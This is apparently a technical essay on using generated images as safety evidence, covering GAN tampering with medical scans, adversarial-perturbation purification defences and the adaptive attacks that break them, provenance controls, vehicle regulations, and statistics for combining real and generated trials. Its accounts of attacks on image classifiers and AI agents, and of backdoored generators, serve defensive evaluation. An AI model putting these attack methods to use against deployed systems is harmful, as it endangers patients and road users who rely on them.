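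Three radiologists each diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that a GAN had added tumours to 30 of them and removed tumours from another 30. They found cancer in 89 of their 90 diagnoses of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of their 90 diagnoses of scans with removed tumours. Screening software that had won a 2017 competition found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removed ones. (The paper's summary gives higher success rates for removal than these counts from its results.) The radiologists made only one wrong diagnosis in 60 on the unaltered scans, so lack of skill does not explain their errors.

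When the radiologists examined 20 more scans, knowing about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. These figures are rough because there were only five scans of each kind. Still, the GAN clearly made a difference, since a radiologist who was looking for fakes identified all ten when Mirsky and colleagues simply pasted in tumours from other scans.

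Training staff to spot fakes is therefore a weak defence, and newer evidence supports this. SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can't Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake* describes a March 2026 study in which 17 radiologists examined 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or a diffusion model called RoentGen. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted. They averaged 75% accuracy once they knew the set contained fakes, and years of experience made no difference. The fakes were entirely artificial, so the results are not directly comparable with results for altered scans, but they show that making a convincing fake no longer requires a specially trained GAN.

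A digital signature works however realistic the fake is. The scanner computes a hash, a short fingerprint $H(x)$ of the scan $x$, and signs it with a secret key. When a viewer receives a scan $x'$, it checks the signature and accepts the scan only if

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

Changing even one pixel of a signed scan changes its fingerprint, and an attacker without the key cannot sign the new one. Encryption protects the scan as it crosses the network. Mirsky and colleagues showed the need for it by intercepting and altering scans inside a working hospital. Scans already in the archive still need a signature, because encrypting the connection does not protect them. Neither measure would help if malicious software controlled the viewer.

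In 2019, a supplier with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic. The DICOM file format already supported signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use them. Signing at the scanner was still a recommendation in 2026. Ta Nea's *Κι όμως το κάνουν!* (2026), a Greek newspaper article on the X-ray study, lists signatures and invisible watermarks at the moment of capture among the measures the study's researchers proposed. Hospitals may not have adopted them, so an assessor can check by altering a copy of a signed test scan and seeing whether the viewer rejects it.

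Legitimate processing also invalidates a signature, so software that turns an MRI scan into a synthetic CT has to sign its own output and record which signed scan it started from.

### Defense-GAN and the attacker who knows about it

Signatures do not help if the attacker alters what the sensor receives, or is entitled to submit the image. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often invisible to people, that an attacker calculates to make a network give a wrong answer. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed removing it with a generator trained only on unaltered images. Before classifying an image $x$, software searches for the closest image that the generator can produce:

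$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The search for $z^*$ is much the same as the one AnoGAN uses to find anomalies. Samangouei and colleagues expected the generator to reproduce the digit but not the perturbation, because it had never learned to produce perturbations.

Samangouei and colleagues reported that, under the strongest attack they tried on handwritten digits, four classifiers labelled 3% to 14% of images correctly without a defense and 92% to 99% with Defense-GAN. The search took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and an attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel back through all those steps. The researchers thought this difficulty helped protect the classifiers.

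*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that attackers can get around defences that merely make the gradient hard to calculate. The gradient shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error, and an attacker normally follows it. Hiding it leaves the classifier's weakness in place, and an approximate gradient may be enough to exploit that weakness.

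They also found a flaw in the principle. Let $P$ be a perfect version of the search, which always returns the closest image the generator can make. Athalye and colleagues found images $x'$ that the generator could itself produce, that looked almost the same as a real digit, and that the classifier $C$ got wrong. The closest generated image to $x'$ is $x'$ itself, so

$$P(x') = x' \quad\Rightarrow\quad C(P(x')) = C(x')$$

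and the classifier is still wrong. Against this attack, a perfect search would leave an accuracy of 0%. The actual search is imperfect and alters even images the generator can produce, which spoiled many of the attacks. A different attack, using an approximate gradient, succeeded 45% of the time and left an accuracy of 55%. Defense-GAN thus did better than the other six defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but partly because its search worked badly. A team that improved the search could make the system less secure.

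### Purification by newer generative models

Cleaning an image in this way is now called purification, and most recent work does it with diffusion models. These add noise to the image, which should mask the perturbation, and then remove the noise. For DiffPure, the best-known method, the originally reported accuracy was 70.64% on small photographs under attack. That test used approximate gradients because computing exact ones through all the denoising steps took too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by storing the image after each step and recalculating the rest when needed. With these gradients, accuracy fell to 45.69%, or 42.75% when the classifier's outputs were averaged over 50 purifications. Accuracy was only 6% to 8% with a purifier based on an energy-based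 model, another kind of generative model.

These attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, but real attackers do not have to stay within that limit. *TARO* (2026) reports an attack whose changes are smoother and closer to the natural variation in images, and denoising does not remove them. The attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0%. The paper's own purifier did substantially better, although its performance against future attacks is unknown.

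Simpler cleaning steps also work less well when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read images of web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purification rarely restores the original image, and diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to images that have not been attacked. A team using a purifier in a vehicle or hospital therefore has to test it for hallucinations, like any other generator that alters sensor data.

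**A safety case should count only results against attackers who know the defence.** The developers should finalise the defence, give the testers its design and weights, and have them build an attack for it. An image should count as safe only if every attack on it fails. If one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and another on a different 30, accuracy is 70% under each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them reduces it to 40%.

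Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test was too weak. For example, an attack allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, and an attack that uses full knowledge of the system should do at least as well as one that does not. If either condition fails, the attack needs improvement, and high accuracy against it is not evidence of security.

### Controls and the threats they cover

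| Control | Threat it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record the origin of weights and data | Unknown or untrusted suppliers | A trusted supplier who is itself compromised |
| Fix versions | Unnoticed replacement of the generator, code or settings | A backdoor in the approved version |
| Choose and record random seeds | A supplier's preset seed that activates a trigger | An insider who learns the new seed |
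| Sign weights, datasets and scans | Changes after signing | Changes before signing |
| Mark generated items | Generated data mistaken for real data | Fakes from someone who omits the mark |
| Retest after any change | New faults and lost coverage | Triggers that the tests do not include |

The record for each generated item should identify the generator file by its hash and list the training data, software version, settings, seed and any source image. If a supplier later admits that a generator was compromised, the team can then find every dataset and detector it affected. Without these records, the team might have to discard unaffected ones as well. Research practice is a poor model for this, because Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez found that the 160 medical studies they reviewed were inconsistent in reporting the details needed to reproduce results. The team should also keep the images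 themselves, because the same seed can give slightly different output on different hardware.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that much of the protection from diffusion purifiers comes from randomness the attacker cannot predict, and that the purifiers remove little of the perturbation itself. In operation, a vehicle with such a purifier should draw fresh random numbers for each image, because a fixed seed would let an attacker reproduce the results. The vehicle should log these numbers securely so that investigators can reproduce the results.

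Signing a model file proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that safe file formats stop a model file from running hidden code when it loads, but do not address malicious behaviour in the model. It also reports that few suppliers sign their models and that platforms share no standard integrity check. The team may therefore have to obtain the hash directly from the supplier through a separate channel.

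Generated items should be marked when they are created, because detecting them later is less dependable. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) describes a method for recognising a model's own images after generation, but tests how a dishonest model owner could evade it with small pixel changes. For training data, a signed list of generated files is safer than a watermark in the pixels, because a detector trained on the images could learn the watermark as a shortcut.

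Any change to the generator requires repeating the tests that support its role, even if the supplier calls it a minor update. Suppose the shuttle team compared 300 real scenes with generated versions and then updates the generator to produce better images of wet roads. The team can reuse the real images unless it used them to tune the update, but it has to regenerate the matching versions and rerun the detector.

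## What regulators and standards ask of generated evidence

For some driverless vehicles, the law already requires part of the record-keeping that protects a generator from tampering. A regulation binds any manufacturer who wants approval to sell a vehicle. Guidance explains how authorities interpret a regulation, and a voluntary standard describes a method that a manufacturer may follow.

### The EU regulation in force

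The most detailed law now in force is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. It governs type approval for fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area or route or park themselves. In type approval, an authority checks a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The driverless shuttle between the station and the campus would need this approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the law from 24 March 2026 but left the rules on simulation unchanged. It also began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, first for automated valet parking.

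Part 4 of the regulation's third annex sets out how a manufacturer must show that a simulation is credible enough to help validate a vehicle. The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook" that covers the simulation tool's purpose, assumptions, limits, versions and data, and compares the tool's results with reality. The assessment then determines the range of uses for which the tool counts as evidence.

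Part 4 defines a model as "a description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process". It does not mention learned generators, but a GAN that represents how a street looks at night fits that definition. However, the regulation defines a *simulation* model as one whose inputs vary over time, so a manufacturer could argue that a batch of unrelated still images is not a simulation. Winning that argument would put the manufacturer at a disadvantage, because it would lose the regulation's own method for showing that the images are credible.

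The verification requirements suit a conventional simulator better than a GAN. The manufacturer must test the code for numerical and logical flaws, compare results with exact solutions where possible, and estimate rounding and similar errors. If a simulator draws a reflection wrongly, an engineer can usually trace the mistake to a formula or a setting. A GAN's code can be faultless while the generator still erases pedestrians, because the fault is in what it learned. An authority could receive every verification document and learn almost nothing about hallucinations, so it has to rely mainly on comparison with real data.

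Other requirements have to be adapted for generators. The regulation treats values inferred from real data as model parameters, and requires a distribution or confidence interval for critical ones that the data do not determine precisely. A generator's weights are parameters by that definition, but an interval for each of several million weights would be uninformative. A sensible substitute is to train several generators from different seeds and report how much the perception system's results vary between them. For uncertainty about the structure of the model, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, which here could mean a GAN and a diffusion model.

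Models with a random element must have a stated variance and allow an exact rerun. CycleGAN meets both conditions trivially because it produces only one night image from each day image, so its variance is zero. Real nights vary, so zero variance points to a weakness here even though it meets the requirement.

Part 4 applies only to tools used for validation, including a camera surrogate if the manufacturer submits the resulting proof as evidence. A generator that removes rain from images while the shuttle is driving is part of the automated driving system, and the authority would assess it as such. A generator that supplies only training images falls outside Part 4, and the authority would judge the trained system by its test results.

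*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU framework as general and qualitative, and as designed for standalone models rather than combinations. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the regulation allows the sensor, environment and vehicle models to be validated together and requires the manufacturer to carry uncertainties through the whole chain. But it gives no method for doing so, and a manufacturer would need one if it placed a GAN between a simulator and a perception system.

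### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

Two new United Nations texts will extend similar requirements to automated driving more widely. Committees of the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved both in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, but neither is yet binding by itself.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the text on 30 July. The regulation becomes law after six months, on 30 January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating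 such a regulation, and notifies the UN if it cannot. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly will not write this one into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*).

Both texts centre on the safety case. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must make sure their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation No. 185 paragraph by paragraph. Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it has an interest in stressing the subject, but the quoted provisions are specific. The manufacturer must state the metrics and targets it used to decide that its tests cover the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case.

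"Coverage" here means how well the test scenarios represent driving situations, which is broader than a generator's coverage of its real data. A million translated images of one junction would add little to the coverage of driving situations.

The texts set no required level of realism. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, written for the simulation company rFpro, London explains that under the draft global regulation, simulation quality must be proportionate to the risk, and manufacturers must explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. One such discrepancy would be a pedestrian whom the perception system finds in the generated image but misses in the real one.

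Older UN regulations on emergency braking, automated lane keeping and driver assistance already accept virtual tests that the manufacturer has validated against physical ones. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) cites these regulations and describes a platform that couples a real car to a simulation for such tests. Its developers were still working on a quantitative measure of how closely the two agree.

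Guidance on the new rules is still being developed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a document explaining how to apply them, including the rules on test environments, went to the UN forum's session of 16–20 November 2026. The European Commission has listed items on credibility and testing for a second phase of work, and the United Kingdom has identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a matching assessment provision, according to the GlobalAutoRegs index of working papers.

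### Voluntary standards for simulation and AI

In 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a standard for judging virtual test environments. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported its release on 5 November. The standard qualifies an environment at three levels: how well it performs, how its developers built it, and how people use it. A manufacturer can submit the result as supporting evidence under Regulation No. 185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

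The standard leaves an important gap for GANs because it does not include a test for the generator itself. Its scope, as ISO described it at the final-draft stage, excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models. A generator that turns a simulator's picture into a realistic camera image does much the same job as a sensor model. Its errors may show up when an assessor tests the whole environment. A policy lead at Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that the company hopes the standard will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

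ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI inside road vehicles and includes a safety life cycle for datasets, so it is most useful for generated training data and for generators that run in the vehicle.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Position of a learned generator |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Law in force | Fits the definition of a model, though the text does not mention it |
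| UN Regulation No. 185 | In force from 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Must meet the credibility criteria for virtual tools |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Binding only through national law | Same general approach |
| ISO/PAS 34506 | Voluntary | Assessed only as part of a whole test environment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Relevant if it runs in the vehicle or supplies training data |

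### Aviation, medicine and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in a March 2024 concept paper. The agency expects developers to define the operating conditions of a learned component, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep test data independent of training data. An applicant who trained a runway-detection network on generated images would have to show that the images represent the runways and weather in those conditions. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that use machine learning.

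The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and Health Canada issued joint principles for machine learning in medicine in 2021. Under these principles, data should represent the intended patients, and training and test sets should be independent. There is no exception for generated data. A test set from a generator that learned from the training patients would be hard to reconcile with the principles. Generated training images don't raise this problem if the test patients are real and separate.

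The FDA also has 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models in device submissions, but it covers only models based on physics or other first principles and excludes standalone machine-learning models. This guidance is the FDA's closest equivalent to the EU's rules for road vehicles, yet it doesn't cover a GAN that fits the EU's definition of a model. Before building the dataset, a company that wants to validate a device partly on GAN images should ask the FDA what evidence it would accept.

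Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and any gaps in it. These duties apply to AI in many medical devices but not directly to road vehicles or aircraft, which the act leaves to sectoral laws. As adopted in 2024, the act applied Article 10 to such devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

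These texts differ far more in legal force than in content. The developer has to show that a simulator or dataset suits a stated use and represents real conditions. The road-vehicle rules and the AI Act also require the developer to record where the data came from.

### A manufacturer submits 50,000 night scenes

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer applies for approval under the EU regulation with very little real night testing. It submits 50,000 daytime images translated into night, each with one labelled pedestrian within 40 metres. The perception system misses the pedestrian in 200 images, or 0.4%, which is below the 1% allowed in the manufacturer's safety case.

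The authority would first consider how critical the images are. They need a full credibility assessment because a pedestrian could die if the system fails to detect them, and the images are the main evidence about night driving. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) could help the manufacturer organise its handbook, although it is industry guidance with no legal force. The left column below lists the regulation's requirements or powers, and the right column applies them to the night scenes.

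| Basis in Part 4 | What the authority could demand |
|---|---|
| A clear test objective and scope | A claim limited to detecting pedestrians at night, without any claim about braking |
| Storage of every version used for certification, and tracing of data to it | The generator file, plus the settings, seed and source image for each scene |
| Reasons for confidence in outside products | The origin of any downloaded weights and proof that nobody has altered them |
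| A description of the data behind the model | The dates, places, cameras and weather of the real night images, and proof that the generator did not learn from the validation scenes |
| Output that reflects the operational design domain | Counts by journey, distance, rain and street lighting |
| Consistency checks that use redundant information | A comparison with laser scans from the same drive, to find pedestrians that the generator erased or added |
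| A justified tolerance for differences from reality | Detection results on matched real and translated night scenes, with the tolerance fixed beforehand |
| Quantified uncertainty and a safety margin | Results from several generators, and a stricter pass mark where they disagree |
| Physical tests by the authority | Night drives at places that the authority chooses |

The count by journey matters because 50,000 images at 30 frames a second amount to less than 28 minutes of video, and could all come from one trip with a handful of pedestrians.

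Now suppose the manufacturer supplies 1,000 matched pairs from independent scenes that represent the route. The perception system misses the pedestrian in both images of three pairs, only in the real image of nine, and only in the translated image of one. It has therefore missed 0.4% of pedestrians in the translated images, as in the full set, but 1.2% in the real ones. Correcting the result from the 50,000 scenes by the difference found in the pairs gives the same estimate:

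$$0.4\% + \frac{9-1}{1000} = 1.2\%$$

The system no longer meets the 1% limit. The 95% margin of error on this estimate is about 0.62 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the pairs. The 1,000 real images alone would have given an estimate of 1.2% with a margin of 0.67 points. The 50,000 translated scenes barely improve the precision because the system rarely fails on both versions of the same scene. They could still help the manufacturer find faults, but the authority should not accept a large number of them as a substitute for real night tests.

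The EU regulation does not specify how the authority should choose its own tests, but Euro NCAP (2025), a voluntary rating scheme for new cars, offers a useful model. A manufacturer that uses virtual testing first submits a dossier and its predicted results. Euro NCAP then selects test cases at random, obtains the manufacturer's simulated data for them, and runs the same cases physically. For the shuttle, the authority could pick places along the route at random and have the manufacturer hand over the translated scenes before anyone films there at night, so that the manufacturer could not adjust the generator to match the real footage.

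Under Regulation No. 185, the generated images would count only as virtual evidence, alongside track and road tests. The assessor could also run confirmatory tests, which may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities, according to a drafting proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. A generator that the manufacturer had validated only on dry nights would therefore be a poor tool for confirming behaviour in night rain.

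### Decisions the rules leave open

None of these road-vehicle rules sets a maximum difference between generated and real results. The manufacturer proposes a tolerance, and the authority decides whether the reasons for it are good enough. The lack of a fixed limit is partly deliberate and partly due to unfinished work. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations, where the points still to be agreed included safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills.

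Extrapolation is a harder problem. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer should choose enough validation scenarios that the toolchain will perform the same way in others. That can be reasonable for a simulator that calculates light from physical laws. A GAN does not calculate its images from such laws, so the assessor should accept them only for conditions in which someone has compared them with real images.

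The rules on updates are also open to interpretation. The manufacturer has to document the changes in each release, but may carry over results from earlier credibility assessments. A Dutch proposal of October 2026, also in the GlobalAutoRegs index, would regulate AI in vehicles through the developer's management processes, so that model updates would not need new approval. For a generator that produces test evidence, carrying results over is defensible when only the file format or logging has changed, but not after retraining.

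## Deciding how much weight generated evidence carries

Since the manufacturer proposes its own tolerance, it has to argue in its safety case that generated results match real ones closely enough for each claim. A reviewer can judge that argument only if the manufacturer states which real evidence supports each claim and what finding would overturn the claim.

### Where generated data enter the argument

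AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such arguments. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages. The team decides which system safety requirements apply to the learned component and turns them into requirements that engineers can test on a model. It then assures the data, trains the model, and verifies it on data that was not used in development. Finally, it checks that the model still meets its requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

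The running example is a car that must obey stop signs. To meet that requirement, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. This target is then translated into an mAP of at least 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and damage. Each translation needs its own justification. For instance, if the team pools the frames from all signs, a detector could miss one sign in 20 completely and still reach 95%.

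The team uses generated data mainly at the data stage, where it must show that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the dataset has too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Paterson and colleagues also allow altered images in the verification set when the team cannot obtain real ones. They require the team to consider the gap between its samples and the real environment, but leave the team to justify that the gap is acceptable.

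They also want the verification set to contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than occurs on the road, so the failure rate on that set does not estimate the rate on the road, even if every image is real. A claim about that rate needs a separate, representative sample.

### Two goals for the reality gap

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, are more specific about what the team should show. Their example is the track detector of a driverless regional train, and they set two goals for synthetic data. The detector's average performance on real and synthetic data should be sufficiently similar, and so should its perception of them:

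$$|P(D_{\text{real}}) - P(D_{\text{syn}})| \le \epsilon_1, \qquad \Delta(A_{\text{real}}, A_{\text{syn}}) \le \epsilon_2$$

Here $P$ is the detector's score on a dataset $D$, and $A$ is the distribution of the detector's neuron activations in chosen layers. $\Delta$ measures the distance between two such distributions. Specialists in safety, AI and railways agree on the limits $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ beforehand.

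The first goal is easy to meet by accident. In the Volkswagen night-driving study, the overall scores of 0.205 and 0.188 differ by 0.017 and would have passed with a limit of 0.02, even though the detector scored twice as well on generated cars as on real ones. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the two datasets must also have similar content, such as the same share of each kind of weather. They added the second goal because the first depends heavily on the datasets compared, and they do not claim that the two measures together are sufficient.

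Thales' *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025) describes a case that met neither goal. The task was to detect an object in acoustic images, with only 28 real examples of it. A rendering program produced synthetic examples, and a GAN restyled them. A network trained on real and synthetic images had an area under the precision–recall curve (where 1 is perfect) of 1.0 on synthetic test images and 0.69 on real ones. Its internal features formed four groups during training because it had learned to distinguish real from synthetic images as well as objects from clutter.

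A network trained only on real images scored 0.55 on the synthetic test images and 0.52 on the real ones. The difference of 0.03 would meet the first goal with a limit of 0.05, though both scores are poor. A similarity requirement therefore always needs to be paired with a minimum score on real data.

Comparing activations over whole datasets can still miss differences between a real image and its generated counterpart. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compare these pairs directly. Software alters each image just enough to shift the network's output by a set amount. The areas it alters most form a map of the evidence the network relies on. If the map covers lane markings in the real image but sky in the generated one, the network has reached the same answer from different evidence.

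Safaei and colleagues tested ten diffusion generators with a steering network and two networks that label road areas and lane lines. Similar outputs and similar appearance predicted similar maps only weakly and inconsistently at best. In a control experiment, the researchers planted a mechanism that the maps revealed but comparing outputs did not. The maps can therefore help find problems, but they are noisy, and nobody has established how large a difference endangers a vehicle. Safaei and colleagues call the method a diagnostic, not a safety certificate.

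For the shuttle, the team could write the claims and the findings that would defeat them as follows. It should do this before testing, because it is easy to find a reason to dismiss a bad result afterwards.

| Claim | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The generated scenes cover the route's conditions | A condition on the route, such as wet cobblestones, that the generator never produces |
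| The labels are correct | An error rate above the limit for any group, such as distant pedestrians |
| The detector performs alike on real and generated scenes | More misses on the real half of matched pairs than the tolerance allows, in any class or condition |
| The detector perceives both alike | Internal features that separate real from generated scenes, or reliance on different parts of the image |
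| The test is independent | A journey, or a generator, that supplied both training and test images |
| The results apply to the vehicle on the road | A change of camera or software version since the test |

Some of these findings require judgement. Features that separate real from generated scenes may have no effect on the output, so the team can address that finding with strong results on matched pairs. But if the matched pairs show extra misses, the team cannot dismiss them by showing that the features are similar.

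### What real trials establish alone

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. A trial here is a separate encounter, such as one pedestrian stepping into the road, not a single video frame.

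*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies this rule to fatal accidents in Germany. Under its most favourable assumptions, directly proving that a perception system is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than a trillion euros.

Using two detectors can reduce the testing needed if they fail independently. If each fails at most once in 100 encounters, both fail together at most once in 10,000, and each needs only about 370 failure-free trials. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors of neural networks had a correlation of about 0.6 on simple image tasks, even when the networks differed in design and training data. With that correlation, two detectors that each miss 1% of encounters would both miss 0.6%, which is 60 times the target of one in 10,000.

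### Letting generated results share the work

Generated results can legitimately reduce the number of real trials if the team measures their error instead of assuming it away. Let $F_i$ be 1 if the system fails on real scene $i$ and 0 if it passes, and let $G_i$ be the result on the generated version. With $n$ such pairs and $k$ further generated scenes with results $G'_j$, the estimated real failure rate is

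$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta\, G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta\, G_i\right)$$

When the weight $\beta$ is 1, this estimate is the generated average plus the mean real-minus-generated difference, which is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. Statisticians call the version with an adjustable weight the method of control variates. A generator that makes every scene too easy does not bias the estimate, because the difference term corrects for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in all its applications.

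When $k$ is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, whose variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(F) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\right]$$

The best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where $F$ is the real result and $G$ the generated one. With $n$ pairs of results and an unlimited number of generated scenes, this weight reduces the variance of the estimate to $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $F$ and $G$. Without generated data, a team would need $n/(1-\rho^2)$ real trials for the same precision. A thousand pairs give the same precision as about 1,960 real trials at $\rho = 0.7$, but only 1,100 at $\rho = 0.3$. With only 10,000 generated scenes, the 1,960 falls to about 1,800.

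Suppose the detector misses 50 pedestrians in the real images and 50 in the generated images across 1,000 pairs. A correlation of 0.7 means that about 36 of the misses occur in the same pairs, and a correlation of 0.3 means about 17 do. In the earlier example with equal miss rates, only 10 misses coincided, which gives a correlation of 0.16. The 1,000 pairs are then worth about 1,026 real trials, a gain that hardly justifies the expense of the generator.

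Giving the generated results too much weight can make the estimate worse. If the real and generated failure rates are equal and the team sets $\beta = 1$, a thousand pairs at $\rho = 0.3$ give only as much precision as about 710 real trials. Below a correlation of 0.5, the team would do better to ignore the generated results than to give them full weight.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tested control variates on real driving at NVIDIA. They rebuilt recorded scenes in a simulator and measured how close the car came to other vehicles. At intersections, 138 real drives with matching simulations, together with 781 simulated drives, gave the same precision as 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, which is possible because the simulator replayed the same scenes and distance is a smooth quantity. Such a high correlation should not be expected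 for missed pedestrians in translated images. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator brought almost no benefit until a learned correction that also used the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to robot manipulation, using intervals that remain valid for small samples. At a correlation of 0.72, combining 60 paired trials with 700 simulated ones saved over 25% of the real trials, making the result about as precise as one from 80 real trials alone. The control-variate formula would have predicted the equivalent of about 115. The difference arises partly because the interval must keep its stated confidence and partly because the weight is fixed at 1. At a correlation near zero, the simulator saved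 no real trials. They also found signs that control-variate intervals can miss the true value more often than stated as simulated trials accumulate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to robots in scenes reconstructed from the real setup.

Matched pairs are not always available. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a test's result from other data, such as drives in another country or by earlier software, and uses its predictions in place of $G$. For a driving model developed on American data and tested on German data, this reduced the variance by 15–20%. With test results from five earlier versions of a model, it reduced the variance for the newest one by 38.4%, making 200 tests as precise as about 325 would otherwise be. That second experiment used a more demanding simulation in place of real tests.

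The network can be trained on any data, but the scenes used in the formula for the final estimate must come from the conditions of actual use. If a team picks the most dramatic night scenes for its 50,000 translations, the estimate will be precise but won't apply to those conditions.

### When no real failure has occurred

This calculation fails if the system passes all $n$ real trials, which is the result a safety engineer hopes for. Every $F_i$ is then zero, so its sample variance is zero, the correlation is 0/0, and $n/(1-\rho^2)$ cannot be calculated.

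Suppose the system passes both the real and the generated scene in each of 1,000 matched pairs, and fails 20 of 50,000 further generated scenes. The estimated failure rate is 0.04%, with an apparent margin of about 0.02 percentage points. But, as with the 300 matched scenes earlier, the pairs show only that the system fails a real scene and passes its generated version at most about 0.3% of the time. The 1,000 real scenes alone give the same bound on the real failure rate.

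With only a few failures, the formula can be calculated but its result is misleading. For two failures in 1,000 trials, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.08% to 0.48%, while the exact binomial interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) describes the exact interval as conservative but guaranteed to reach its stated confidence level. It would be sensible to collect a few dozen real failures before relying on an estimated correlation. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 30 would take about 300,000 real trials, ten times as many as the failure-free test.

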